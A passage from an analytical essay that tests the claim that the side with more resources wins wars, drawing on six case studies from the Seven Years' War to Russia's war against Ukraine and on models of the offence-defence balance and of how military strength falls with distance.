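*War Is in the Error Term* takes this reasoning further. Two governments that can see each other's strength can usually find a deal that reflects it and avoids the damage of a war. Governments therefore fight because of something they couldn't see or judged differently, so the factors scholars can measure, including resources, may be poor predictors of when war breaks out. By the same logic, these factors may also be poor predictors of who wins, even if power has a large effect on what states get without a war.

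Some evidence fits this account. Carroll and Kenkel used their score to repeat an earlier study of when states fight. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the benefits had most of the power. If the benefits were already divided in line with the balance of power, the stronger state would have less to gain from war.

The textbook chapter on the balance of power gives two results for 1816 to 2014 that its author finds hard to reconcile. A state was more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it was compared with its opponent, yet pairs of states with a large gap in power were less likely to have one. Both can be true if a large gap discourages both sides, but the weaker one more. The weaker state avoids provoking its rival, and the stronger one often gets what it wants without force. By the chapter's estimate, though, even a state with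 ten times its opponent's CINC score has odds of starting a confrontation only about 21 percent higher than a state equal to its opponent, and those odds are tiny to begin with.

But selection can't explain all of the poor results for CINC, the usual measure of power. Carroll and Kenkel's data include disputes that ended before any war, including some where a state gave in to a threat. CINC still predicted badly, and the learned score did much better on the same disputes with the same underlying data. So part of the problem was how CINC combines its components.

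Selection can also make resources look more important than they are. Strong states choose many of their wars and can avoid the ones they expect to lose. Democracies have won a larger share of the wars they started than of the wars others started against them. This choice may explain part of the gap, although attackers also gain from surprise and preparation. When a strong state decides against attacking a well-defended neighbour, the weaker side has succeeded, but the data on wars don't include that success.

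In the example of the 100 crises, suppose the weaker state concedes in 45, the stronger one backs down in 15, and they fight in the remaining 40, with the stronger side again winning 60 percent of the wars. The stronger side then gets its way in 69 percent of all crises, not much more than its share of wars won. If the stronger side backs down in 30 and the weaker one concedes in 30, the figure falls to 54 percent, and the war record overstates the value of resources. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers would need to know which demands states considered but never made, and which concessions they offered before anyone threatened them, but governments seldom record such demands and often keep such concessions secret.

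## Wars between technological equals

Large data sets mix wars between equals with wars between very unequal opponents, so they can't show clearly how much resources matter when the weapons are alike. Histories of single wars can help, because a historian can follow the balance of resources from year to year and examine why the fighting stopped. A fair way to avoid picking wars that suit a theory is to choose those in which both sides had broadly the same kinds of weapons, regardless of who won. This rule excludes colonial wars and the Gulf War of 1991. Six wars that meet it are the Seven Years' War, the American Civil War, the two world wars, the Iran-Iraq War and Russia's war against Ukraine.

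No single measure of resources works for all six wars. Population is the best measure available for the eighteenth century, and economists have estimated GDP for both world wars.

### The Seven Years' War

In 1756 Prussia had between 4 and 5 million people. Austria, France, Russia and Sweden, all at war with Prussia by the end of 1757, had more than 60 million. Austria wanted to recover Silesia, a rich province that Frederick the Great had seized in 1740. Prussia's only strong ally was Britain, and even counting Britain and the German state of Hanover, the other side had about four times as many people. All the armies used smoothbore muskets and cannon.

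Frederick's victories at Rossbach and Leuthen in 1757 did not end the war, and Prussia could not replace its trained soldiers as fast as it lost them. At Kunersdorf in August 1759, Frederick lost about 19,000 of his 50,000 men to a combined Russian and Austrian army, and Berlin was almost undefended. The Russian and Austrian commanders could not agree on who should advance, so neither did. By the end of 1761 the coalition had taken two of Frederick's most important fortresses, and Prussia was close to collapse. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick, made peace with him and lent him troops. The peace of 1763 left Prussia with all its prewar territory, including Silesia.

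Elizabeth's death was pure luck for Frederick, but he was still fighting when she died because the coalition had failed for five years to use its advantage. Its members wanted different things, and the Russian army usually marched back to the Vistula each winter to find food. A British-paid army in western Germany kept the French busy. Prussia also extracted money from Saxony, which it had occupied at the start of the war, and debased its own coins.

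Someone who shares Kennedy's view could answer that population is the wrong measure of resources. Britain had less than half as many people as France but a bigger navy and much better credit. It borrowed about £60 million for the war, more than a third of what it spent, and took Canada from the French. This explains Britain's victories overseas well, but it explains Prussia's survival less well, because Britain gave Prussia only £670,000 a year for four years and Prussia did most of its fighting against Austria and Russia.

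### The American Civil War

The states that stayed in the Union had about 22 million people in 1860, and the eleven that left had about 9 million, of whom 3.5 million were enslaved. The Union therefore had 2.4 times as many people and about four times as many free people. It also produced roughly nine-tenths of the country's manufactured goods. The two armies were otherwise very similar. Both relied on muzzle-loading rifles, and many of their generals had been classmates at West Point.

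The Confederacy only had to make the North give up, not conquer it, and for two years its main army in Virginia won more battles than it lost. But the Union could replace its losses, and it gradually took away the South's means of fighting. Its navy blockaded Southern ports and captured New Orleans, the Confederacy's largest city, in 1862. After emancipation, about 180,000 Black soldiers joined the Union army, most of them from slave states, so the Confederacy lost workers as the Union gained soldiers. At the start of 1862, the Union had about twice as many soldiers present with their units as the Confederacy. By the start of 1865 it had about three times as many, and the Confederate armies surrendered that spring.

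Of the six wars, the American Civil War is the easiest for the resource-scale claim to explain, but its outcome was still in doubt as late as August 1864. Abraham Lincoln expected to lose the November election to a party whose platform called for an end to the fighting. Union troops took Atlanta in September, and Lincoln won comfortably. The North's factories would have mattered little if voters had decided that the war wasn't worth continuing.

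### The First World War

In 1914 Germany planned to beat France in six weeks, before Russia had finished mobilising. It had good reason to hurry, because the Allies had more resources. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, add up each side's 1913 output and find that the Allies began the war with 2.9 times as much as Germany and its partners. By November 1918, after Russia had dropped out and the United States had joined the Allies, the ratio was 4.6.

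These totals include the colonies, which contributed much less than their size suggests. Britain's colonies, excluding dominions such as Canada and Australia, had 380 million people, more than eight times Britain's population, but produced only slightly more than Britain did. Most of that output went to keeping the colonies' own people alive, and the rest was far from the front and hard for thinly staffed colonial governments to collect. If only the great powers are counted, the Allied advantage was 1.8 to one in 1914 and 2.5 to one in 1918.

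Both of those figures use each country's 1913 output. But by 1918 British output had risen 15 percent, while Germany's had fallen 18 percent and Austria's 27 percent. French output fell by more than a third. Adjusting for these changes gives a great-power ratio of about 2.1 in 1916 and 3.4 in 1918.

Much of the difference came from farming. When the British and American governments needed more food, they let farmers charge more for it, and farmers grew more. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, the armies took young men and horses off the land, and the few factories switched from making cloth and tools to making weapons. Peasants then had nothing to buy with their earnings, so they kept their grain and ate it. The governments made this worse by holding food prices down. Each country often had enough food overall, but its cities went hungry. Germany was much richer than Russia, but it also had many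 small, unproductive farms, and its cities suffered almost as badly.

Russia's defeat in the First World War is hard to explain by size alone. Russia collapsed before Germany did, even though it had two and a half times Germany's population and a slightly larger economy, and Germany was also fighting Britain and France.

With Russia out of the war, Germany tried again for a quick victory in March 1918 and broke through the British lines. According to Broadberry and Harrison, underfed German soldiers stopped to eat and drink what they found in the Allied trenches. The Allies had the supplies to regroup, and by November Germany had asked for an armistice while its army was still on foreign soil.

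The historian Richard Overy objected that Harrison's similar account of the Second World War gave no role to morale, politics and organisation. Broadberry and Harrison reply that these things mattered but depended on resources. They argue that a losing country worked hard to improve its organisation and morale, and usually succeeded if it had enough supplies to keep fighting. This fits Britain and France in 1914 and 1918 well. But a country can learn from the first attack only if it survives it, and we can't work out how often countries survive from a war that the richer side won.

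The Allies' lead in soldiers was also much smaller than their lead in output. Over the whole war they mobilised 41 million men and the Central Powers 25.6 million, a ratio of 1.6. Their wealth gave them a larger lead in some kinds of equipment. For example, they built more than twice as many aircraft as the Central Powers.

### The Second World War

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the war at about the beginning of 1942. Until then, Germany and Japan won repeatedly through surprise, speed and better fighting, against countries that were richer overall. After that it became a war of attrition, in which "economic fundamentals reasserted themselves".

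His yearly figures for the great powers put the Allies ahead throughout, with 2.4 times the Axis output in 1938 and never less than twice as much. But they count the coalitions as they stood in 1942. They therefore include the Soviet Union and the United States from the beginning, although neither was fighting Germany until 1941. Adding up only the great powers that were at war at the time gives a very different picture of the early years:

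| Date | Allied output as a multiple of Axis output, 1942 coalitions | The same, countries then at war |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1939 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Late 1940 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Summer 1941 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The early Axis victories are less surprising when the two sides' output is compared. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, Britain and France together had only about 1.2 times the output of Germany and Austria. France fell in six weeks, Italy joined the winning side, and Britain, not counting its empire, was left with about half the output of its enemies. The invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 made the two sides roughly equal in output. The Axis did not face opponents with twice its output until December 1941, when Japan attacked the United States and Germany also declared war on it.

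The fall of France still counts against the claim, because the side with slightly more resources lost quickly and completely. It also shows how a short campaign can change the balance of resources in a longer war. Harrison calculates that by 1942 the Axis controlled so much of Europe and Asia that the territory held by the Allies had produced only 1.3 times as much in 1938 as the territory held by the Axis, or 1.1 times as much if China is excluded.

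Conquered economies were worth less than that in practice. French output had halved by 1944. Germany took 30 to 40 percent of what France, the Netherlands and Norway produced, but much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, which it had invaded partly for their food. Meanwhile, American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. From 1942 to 1944, the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks.

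The ratio of five to one in 1945 is poor evidence that resources decided the war, because by then bombing, blockade and invasion were destroying the German and Japanese economies. The ratios for 1942 and 1943 are more useful, since they date from before the outcome was clear. An advantage of a little over two to one was enough to win, but victory took more than three years.

The war between Germany and the Soviet Union fits much less well. The two economies were about the same size in 1938, but the German invasion cut Soviet output to about 0.7 of Germany's in 1942 and 1943, and 0.8 in 1944. Harrison's book originally put the Soviet Union slightly ahead again from 1943, but a spreadsheet error had inflated the Soviet figures. On the corrected figures, the Soviet Union had the smaller economy when it stopped Germany at Stalingrad and Kursk. Harrison estimates that about nine-tenths of German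 forces were in the east at the time.

The Soviet Union turned a smaller output than Germany's into more weapons. In 1942 it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns, while Germany built 6,200. Both were spending just over 60 percent of national income on the war, so the difference came mainly from what they made and how they made it. Soviet factories turned out a few standard designs in huge numbers. German industry still relied on skilled craftsmen and kept changing its designs, and it also had to build 244 submarines that year for the war against Britain. American and British aid let Soviet industry concentrate on weapons. The Soviet state also used force to stop farmers from withholding food from the towns, as they had in 1917.

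Harrison calls the Soviet Union the exception that proves the rule, because it mobilised like a much richer country. But the Soviet case seems to weaken the rule that the side with more resources wins when technology is equal. That rule requires rivals to convert their resources into military strength at similar rates, and the Soviet Union and its opponent did so at very different rates despite having similar technology.

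### The Iran-Iraq War

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iran had about 39 million people and Iraq about 13 million. Iran's forces had American and British equipment, and Iraq's had Soviet and French equipment of much the same generation. The match was imperfect because Iraq later used chemical weapons on a large scale.

Saddam Hussein expected a short war against Iran, whose revolution had just purged its officer corps. His army stalled within weeks, and by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven it out of most of the territory it had taken and crossed into Iraq. Iran then spent six years on the attack, often with waves of lightly armed volunteers. It captured the Faw peninsula in 1986 but never took Basra. In the spring and summer of 1988, Iraq retook Faw and most of its other lost ground. Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in July, and the ceasefire began in August.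 The eight-year war killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border unchanged.

Iran had three times Iraq's population but could not equip its people to fight. The revolution had cut it off from American spare parts, so many of its aircraft and tanks stopped working, and the United States pressed other countries not to sell it arms. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states lent Iraq tens of billions of dollars, which it spent mostly on Soviet and French weapons. During the second half of the war, Iraq imported roughly three times as much weaponry as Iran by value, and by 1988 it had several times as many tanks.

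Supporters of the resource-scale claim can reasonably count the Gulf states' money as part of Iraq's resources, which would mean Iran was never the stronger side. But nobody comparing the two countries in 1980 could have known how much their neighbours would lend. If we can add a backer's wealth whenever the poorer country does well, the claim can never be wrong. It is fairer to count the aid that actually arrives, for both sides, and to treat the result as a description of the war, not as something anyone could have predicted.

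### Russia's war against Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine entered the war with much the same Soviet-designed tanks, guns and aircraft, and each has since copied the other's drones. But Russia has more long-range missiles and has nuclear weapons, which it has not used. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's and its population was more than three times as large.

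By 2025 Russia's lead over Ukraine in output had grown, but its lead in military spending had shrunk sharply. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military that year, or 7.5 percent of its GDP, while Ukraine spent $84 billion, or 40 percent of its GDP. These figures imply that Russia's economy was twelve times as large as Ukraine's, but Russia spent only 2.3 times as much on its military. In 2016 it had spent about 18 times as much, based on SIPRI's growth figures.

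This looks much like Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. If Russia had spent 40 percent of its GDP, as Ukraine did, it would have had about $1 trillion a year for the war. Its government has evidently decided it can't, or would rather not, ask that much of its people.

Ukraine could not have spent so much without help. According to PISM's *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine*, the European Union and its members have provided €195 billion in aid of all kinds since the invasion, and the United States has provided about €115 billion. Much of this pays for pensions, schools and other civilian costs, which lets Ukraine spend its own taxes on the army. For 2026 Ukraine needed almost €72 billion from its partners to cover its spending.

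Ukraine's $84 billion excludes the military aid it receives, because SIPRI counts that aid as spending by the donor. US military aid fell from an average of €17.3 billion a year before 2025 to €0.4 billion in 2025, as Zaikova reports in *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*. European countries raised theirs by 67 percent. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026) puts total military aid for 2025 at 13 percent below the average of the previous three years. These figures imply about €30 billion of military aid in 2025. Adding that to Ukraine's own spending reduces Russia's advantage to about 1.6 to one.

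That ratio is rough, and Russia's real advantage is probably larger, because donors don't always deliver their promised aid within the year and a dollar buys more shells in a Russian factory than in a German one. Ukraine also can't easily buy some weapons even when it has the money. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026) notes that Europe has few alternatives to American systems such as the Patriot, which shoots down missiles.

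Russia, the richer side, also tried for a quick victory and failed. Its troops had left the area around Kyiv by April 2022, and Ukraine took back much of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson that autumn. Ukraine's large offensive in 2023 stalled in Russian minefields. Russia then advanced slowly, with heavy losses, for about two years.

Russia's advance had largely stopped by December 2026. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that a Russian push that autumn in the eastern Donbas region, centred on the small town of Dobropillia, had not broken through. Further north, a Ukrainian offensive had driven one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, found that Russia had lost ground on balance for six weeks in a row, and judged it very likely that the offensive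 was spent. However, the net loss was smallest in the sixth week, and Russia was still gaining ground in places.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Ukraine has retaken more than 1,200 square kilometres during 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*. This is one side's claim, and even if it is right, the area is 0.2 percent of the country, while Russia still holds about a fifth. American-brokered talks were under way. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) quotes the CIA director as saying that Vladimir Putin had more or less promised that Ukraine would fall this winter, and might have to consider diplomacy if it did not.

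After almost five years of fighting, longer than the First World War, Russia had neither won nor lost, despite having twelve times Ukraine's economic output. Ukraine's position depends on foreign governments that can change their policies, as the American government did in 2025.

### What the six have in common

| War | Larger side | Its advantage at the start | Its advantage later | Length | Result | What decided it |
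|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Years' War | Austria, France, Russia and their allies | 4 to 1 in people | about 3 to 1 after Russia left | 7 years | Prussia kept its territory | Poor cooperation in the coalition, British help, Russia's change of ruler |
| American Civil War | Union | 2.4 to 1 in people, 2 to 1 in soldiers | 3 to 1 in soldiers | 4 years | Union victory | Attrition, blockade and Lincoln's re-election |
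| First World War | Allies | 1.8 to 1 in GDP | 3.4 to 1 | 4 years | Allied victory | Hunger and economic collapse, American entry |
| Second World War | Allies, except in 1940–41 | 1.2 to 1 in GDP | 0.5 to 1 in 1940, 2.1 to 1 in 1942, 3.1 to 1 in 1944 | 6 years | Allied victory | Soviet resistance and American production |
| Iran-Iraq War | Iran | 3 to 1 in people | 1 to 3 in arms imports | 8 years | Draw | Foreign money and arms for Iraq |
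| Russia-Ukraine | Russia | 9 to 1 in GDP | 12 to 1 in GDP, 1.6 to 1 in military spending with aid | almost 5 years so far | Undecided | Ukraine's mobilisation and foreign aid have prevented defeat |

The larger side won three of the five finished wars. In all three, it eventually put a large part of its economy into the war and could reach the enemy's home territory. In the other two, the coalition against Prussia had trouble coordinating and keeping its armies in the field, and Iran had people but not the weapons to arm them. Russia, still fighting in Ukraine, has kept most of its economy out of the war. In these wars, resources mattered most when states mobilised fully and fought for years, and least when the fighting ended early or the richer side couldn't get its resources to the front.

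Events within the wars support the idea that time favours the richer side. The Union recovered from its defeats in Virginia, and the Allies recovered from the German breakthrough of 1918, but France had no time to recover in 1940. Comparing the six wars with each other does not support the idea, because all six were long and the larger side failed to win the two longest.

Most attempts at a quick victory in these wars failed. Germany failed in 1914 and again in the Soviet Union in 1941, as did Japan against the United States, Iraq in 1980 and Russia in 2022. The defeat of France was the main exception. But this record makes quick victory look harder than it is. A war that one side wins in a few weeks rarely becomes famous as a contest of resources, so it is unlikely to appear on a list like this one. For instance, Prussia's seven-week defeat of Austria in 1866 is missing, partly because the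 Prussians had a faster-firing rifle and the two sides' weapons were therefore not equal.

Two cases fit the pattern badly even after these allowances. Germany and the Soviet Union both mobilised more than half their economies and fought for almost four years on a single land front, which should have favoured Germany's larger economy. The Soviet Union won, although it had help from allies who drew off a growing share of German forces. In the First World War, Russia had more people and slightly more output than Germany, fought close to home for three years and collapsed. The Soviet Union was still poor in the Second World War, but it managed its food supply and factories much better. Broadberry and Harrison are probably right that rich countries usually find this easier, but a difference in income can't explain why the same country collapsed in one war and won the other within 25 years.

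Six wars are too few to establish the pattern. If we count anything short of victory as a failure, three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The two world wars are not really separate tests, since the second grew out of the first and involved most of the same states. There are also nearly as many explanations as wars. We can use mobilisation, distance, allies or income per person to explain away a result that contradicts the claim, and with so few cases it is hard to tell whether the explanation is correct.

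A few cases can disprove the claim that the side with more resources always wins. In the Seven Years' War, Prussia held out against enemies with about four times the population of its own side. It did more than survive, because it kept Silesia, which the coalition had gone to war to take. Prussia might well have lost if Empress Elizabeth of Russia had lived another year, but if one ruler's death can save the weaker side, resources did not settle the outcome.

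The world wars may also be a special case. Broadberry and Harrison point out that before 1914 no state was rich or well organised enough to put more than half its income into a war, because too many people had to work the land. They argue that after 1945 no state needed to, since nuclear weapons gave any large or rich country enormous destructive power for a few billion dollars. They thought it unlikely that any state would mobilise on that scale again. But Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, spent 40 percent of its GDP on its military in 2025, close to the share the United States spent in 1944.

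## The advantage of defending and the cost of distance

An army large enough to win on equal terms can still fail to conquer its neighbour, because defenders usually have two advantages. They can dig in and fire from cover while the attackers cross open ground, and they fight close to their own depots and hospitals. An invader needs enough extra force to overcome both.

In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a bigger advantage for the defender. If an attacker needs a $3 billion army to push out a $1 billion one, the balance is three to one.

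To conquer a neighbour, the larger side needs a resource advantage greater than this cost ratio. If the ratio is three to one, twice the neighbour's resources would not be enough, but four times would.

The defender's advantage also means that two armies with the same weapons are not equally lethal, so it matters which of Lanchester's laws applies. Suppose each defender destroys enemies three times as fast as each attacker. Under the linear law, the attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Under the square law, it needs only about 1.7 times (√3). An attack by 200 units on 100 would fail under the linear law but succeed under the square law, with 100 attackers left. With Hartley's average exponent of 0.7, the attacker would need 4.8 times the defender's numbers.

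### The three-to-one rule

The best-known figure for the defender's advantage is the three-to-one rule. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats it as the ratio of forces an attacker needs to break through at a single point, not the ratio between whole armies.

An army can reach that ratio at one point even if it is smaller overall. Suppose a defender with 100 units has to guard ten sectors and puts 10 in each, because it doesn't know where the attack will come. If the rule holds, the attacker can guard nine sectors with 4 units each, since 10 units can't break through 4. That takes 36 units, so an army of 66 would have 30 left to attack the tenth sector at three to one. An army of 100 could attack it at more than six to one.

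This calculation depends on surprise. If the defender keeps 30 of its units in reserve and gets them to the right sector in time, the army of 100 can outnumber it there by only about two to one. Germany broke through in March 1918 by a similar concentration. It had only slightly more divisions on the Western Front than the Allies, but it massed more than 70 of them against fewer than 30 British ones before Allied reserves could arrive.

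The evidence for the rule is weak. Liang and Zhong list several complaints, including that its supporters have not defined the units properly and that there are too few reliable data to test it. In the late 1980s, Western analysts argued over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of Germany. John Mearsheimer defended the rule, while Joshua Epstein rejected it, partly because many past attackers had won with less than it requires.

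But these victories don't show that three to one is too high in general, because commanders, like governments, choose when to fight. They attack where the defenders look tired or badly placed. Many attacks that would have failed were never made, so the records leave them out.

The ratio an attacker needs also depends on how many losses it will accept. Suppose an attacker outnumbers the defenders three to one but gives up after losing a third of its force, while the defenders fight to the end. The attacker wins under the square law if each defender is less than five times as lethal as each attacker, but under the linear law only if each defender is less lethal than each attacker. Three to one could therefore be far more than an attacker needs, or far too little.

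### How strength falls with distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the standard account of how distance weakens a state in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). He assumed that a state is strongest at home and that its usable force falls with every kilometre from home, at a rate he called the loss-of-strength gradient. In his model, the border between two rivals lies where their remaining strengths are equal.

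Suppose one state has a strength of 100, the other has 60, and their capitals are 1,000 km apart. If each loses *g* units of strength per kilometre, the border is *x* kilometres from the stronger state's capital, where

100 − *gx* = 60 − *g*(1000 − *x*).

Solving this gives *x* = 500 + 20/*g*. If each side loses 0.05 units per kilometre, the border is 900 km from the stronger state's capital, and each side can bring 55 units to it. If the stronger state attacked the weaker one's capital, it would arrive with 50 units and face 60, so the weaker state holds out. At a loss of 0.04, the two are equally strong at the weaker state's capital. Below 0.04, the stronger state can overrun its rival at home. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe this as a world in which the weaker state is nowhere as strong as its rival.

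These figures leave out the advantage of fighting from cover. If the stronger state needs 1.5 times the defender's strength to win, it has to arrive with more than 90 units, so it must lose less than 0.01 units per kilometre on the way. At about that rate of loss, a lead of 1.7 to 1 at home is only just enough for a war 1,000 km away.

In Boulding's model, the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths, not their ratio. If both states doubled their forces, to 200 and 120, the stronger one would lose 0.05 per kilometre, arrive with 150 and win. But this assumes that a large army loses no more strength on the way than a small one. If the journey instead uses up half of any army, the stronger state arrives with 100 against 120, and doubling doesn't change the outcome. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because every extra division needs its own trucks, fuel and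 guards.

A state can also shorten the distance. In the example with a loss of 0.05, a base 200 km closer to the enemy helps the stronger state as much as 10 more units at home would. Boulding suggested that the United States could improve its position against the Soviet Union more cheaply by keeping forces in Europe than by enlarging its forces overall. Demarest and colleagues complain that strategists tend to forget distance, and found that none of the works in a US war college's bibliography on national power discussed it.

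Kilometres are a poor measure of distance, though, because ships carry heavy loads far more cheaply than trucks do. In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, Schelling (1963) notes that the model works equally well if we measure distance by the cost of transport. In 1982 Britain sent a fleet about 13,000 km to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, which is only a few hundred kilometres from them. The first British bombing raid needed eleven tanker aircraft to get one bomber to its target and back. Britain still won in ten weeks. It had a much larger economy than Argentina, and it was fighting for small islands that Argentina also had to supply by sea or air.

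Boulding later thought that cheaper transport and long-range missiles were making the loss of strength gradient less important. Kieran Webb replied in 2007 that air power had not removed the need for ground forces stationed close to the fighting.

Schelling's main objections are that the model has only two countries and no uncertainty. A model with two countries probably can't explain how the Americans won independence from Britain, since France joined the war on their side. In the model, an advancing army stops where the two sides are equally strong, but Clausewitz warned that an army that loses momentum deep in enemy territory may have to retreat a long way. Without uncertainty, the model also can't explain a gamble such as Germany's attempt to beat France quickly in 1914.

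Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, derive borders from costs instead of assuming them. Each rival in their model decides separately whether to fight for each piece of land. Effort costs more farther from home, and entering each fight has a fixed cost. Suppose each piece is worth 100 and a side's chance of winning it equals its share of the total effort. With no fixed cost, both sides fight over everything. With a fixed cost of 16, a state stays out of any place where effort costs it more than 1.5 times what it costs its rival, because it would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting there. Each side then has land to itself, with a contested belt in between.

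In Adamson and Kimbrough's laboratory experiments, higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more common, as the model predicts. This was true even when the players didn't know how effort affected their chance of winning. A weaker state may therefore keep distant land that a stronger one could take but doesn't think is worth the expense.

Distance may also help explain why comparisons of national power predict conflict so poorly. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have misread the effects of relative power because they forgot the gradient. A data set of national power would record the two states in Boulding's example as 100 and 60, although the weaker one has the advantage at its own capital.

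### When both sides keep building

The balance between attack and defence can change even if the weapons and the map stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine what happens when both sides build more. In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its force evenly along the front because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates as much force as it can at a few points.

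In their main example, the front has ten points, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If the defender has two units in total, for example, it has 0.2 at each point. An attacker with two units can put a full unit at two of the points, and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 gets through at each, or 1.2 in all. The same calculation for other sizes gives these results:

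| Defender's force | Force that gets through if the attacker has the same | If the attacker has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides add force, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps, but the defender benefits later because it eventually has no gaps left. With five units, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit more than one unit against any one point, so even an attacker with ten times the resources would fail. The force a defender needs depends on the length of its front, not the size of its enemy, which is a serious problem for the resource-scale claim.

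A supporter of the claim could reply that attacks come in waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round. They expected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not examined this in depth. If both sides kept sending units to the same point, the attacker would lose about two units for every one it destroyed. It could still win if it had more than twice the defender's reserves, so the ratio of resources would matter again.

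Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that more money on both sides might have helped France in 1940. France's fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went around it. But the French had also sent their best mobile troops into Belgium and left the Ardennes thinly held, so a longer line might not have been enough.

Their other example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies tricked the Germans into guarding many possible landing sites, then concentrated on five beaches. Sword Beach became so crowded that landing more troops would have been hard. The Germans could have defended every likely beach if the armies on both sides had been much larger, and the Allies might have landed too few troops to advance if both had been much smaller.

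The same pattern appears in a model of software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it first. If a program has 10 flaws and each side independently finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each side finds all 10, the attacker has none.

Equal technology could help the defender, because two sides with the same tools may find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the defender finds 500 while the attacker finds 600. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to find 300 flaws that the defender missed. If they find flaws in the same order, the attacker gets only the 100 that its extra effort turned up, and an attacker with no more resources than the defender would get none.

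However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone who is slow to install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defence. New software also brings new flaws. If technology stopped advancing, programs might change less, and defenders would have a better chance of finding every flaw.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes how the opposite pattern could arise. In its model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down defences, and it wears them down more as the defender spends more. A defender may at first get more from each extra dollar than the attacker does, then lose this advantage as its spending grows. But the advantage concerns only the next dollar each side spends, so the defender could lose it even while attacks succeeded less often overall.

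Missile defence may never reach the stage that favours the defender. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If an enemy fires 10 missiles at a ship and the ship fires 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through. To let only two of the 100 through, the ship would need about 240 interceptors, which is 24 times as many interceptors for 10 times as many missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. A weaker state that relies on nuclear retaliation benefits from the same arithmetic.

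Drones could hover around a target and coordinate their movements, so a defender might be able to surround a ship with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour defence.

States could keep building weapons even after weapons stopped improving. A state with a short land border might then defend it so densely that it became very hard to invade, while its ships and cities became easier to destroy. Larger states would still have some advantage in defence, though this wouldn't help them conquer others. A country with four times the land and resources of another of the same shape has only about twice the border, so it can guard each kilometre with twice the force.

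Biology could be worse for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the balance between attack and defense may be especially decisive when a technology approaches its limits, because defenders can no longer rely on having better AI than attackers. Even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

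### Why a middling balance may be worst

Many scholars have argued that war becomes more likely as attack gets easier. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe accept this in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, but argue that states fare worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle. If defence is much easier, a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. If attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. In between, states have to arm heavily to deter each other, and their wars are long and destructive when deterrence fails.

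High military spending can make war more attractive, because the winner can stop paying for arms. Suppose two equal states each earn 1 unit a year and share disputed income worth another 0.2. Each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The winner of a war would get all the disputed income and half of the loser's ordinary income, but pay 0.1 a year for the damage. In Bressler and colleagues' simplest model, if each state spends 10 percent of its ordinary income on arms, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 63 percent. If each spends 30 percent, a chance of about 50 percent is enough.

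Their model also suggests that an extra unit of arms raises the odds of victory most when neither attacker nor defender has an advantage. If attack is much easier than defence, attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. If defence is much easier, the defender will probably win whichever side has the slightly larger army. States therefore spend the most on arms when neither side has an advantage, so the conditions that best suit the resource-scale claim are close to those that make war most costly.

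Bressler and colleagues give the unification of China in 221 BC as an example of what happens when attack becomes easier. Rival states had fought for more than 250 years before Qin conquered the others in nine, which Bressler and colleagues attribute partly to better siege weapons. Qin's reforms, which Dziubiński and colleagues stressed, may have mattered as much.

### Is there a single balance to measure?

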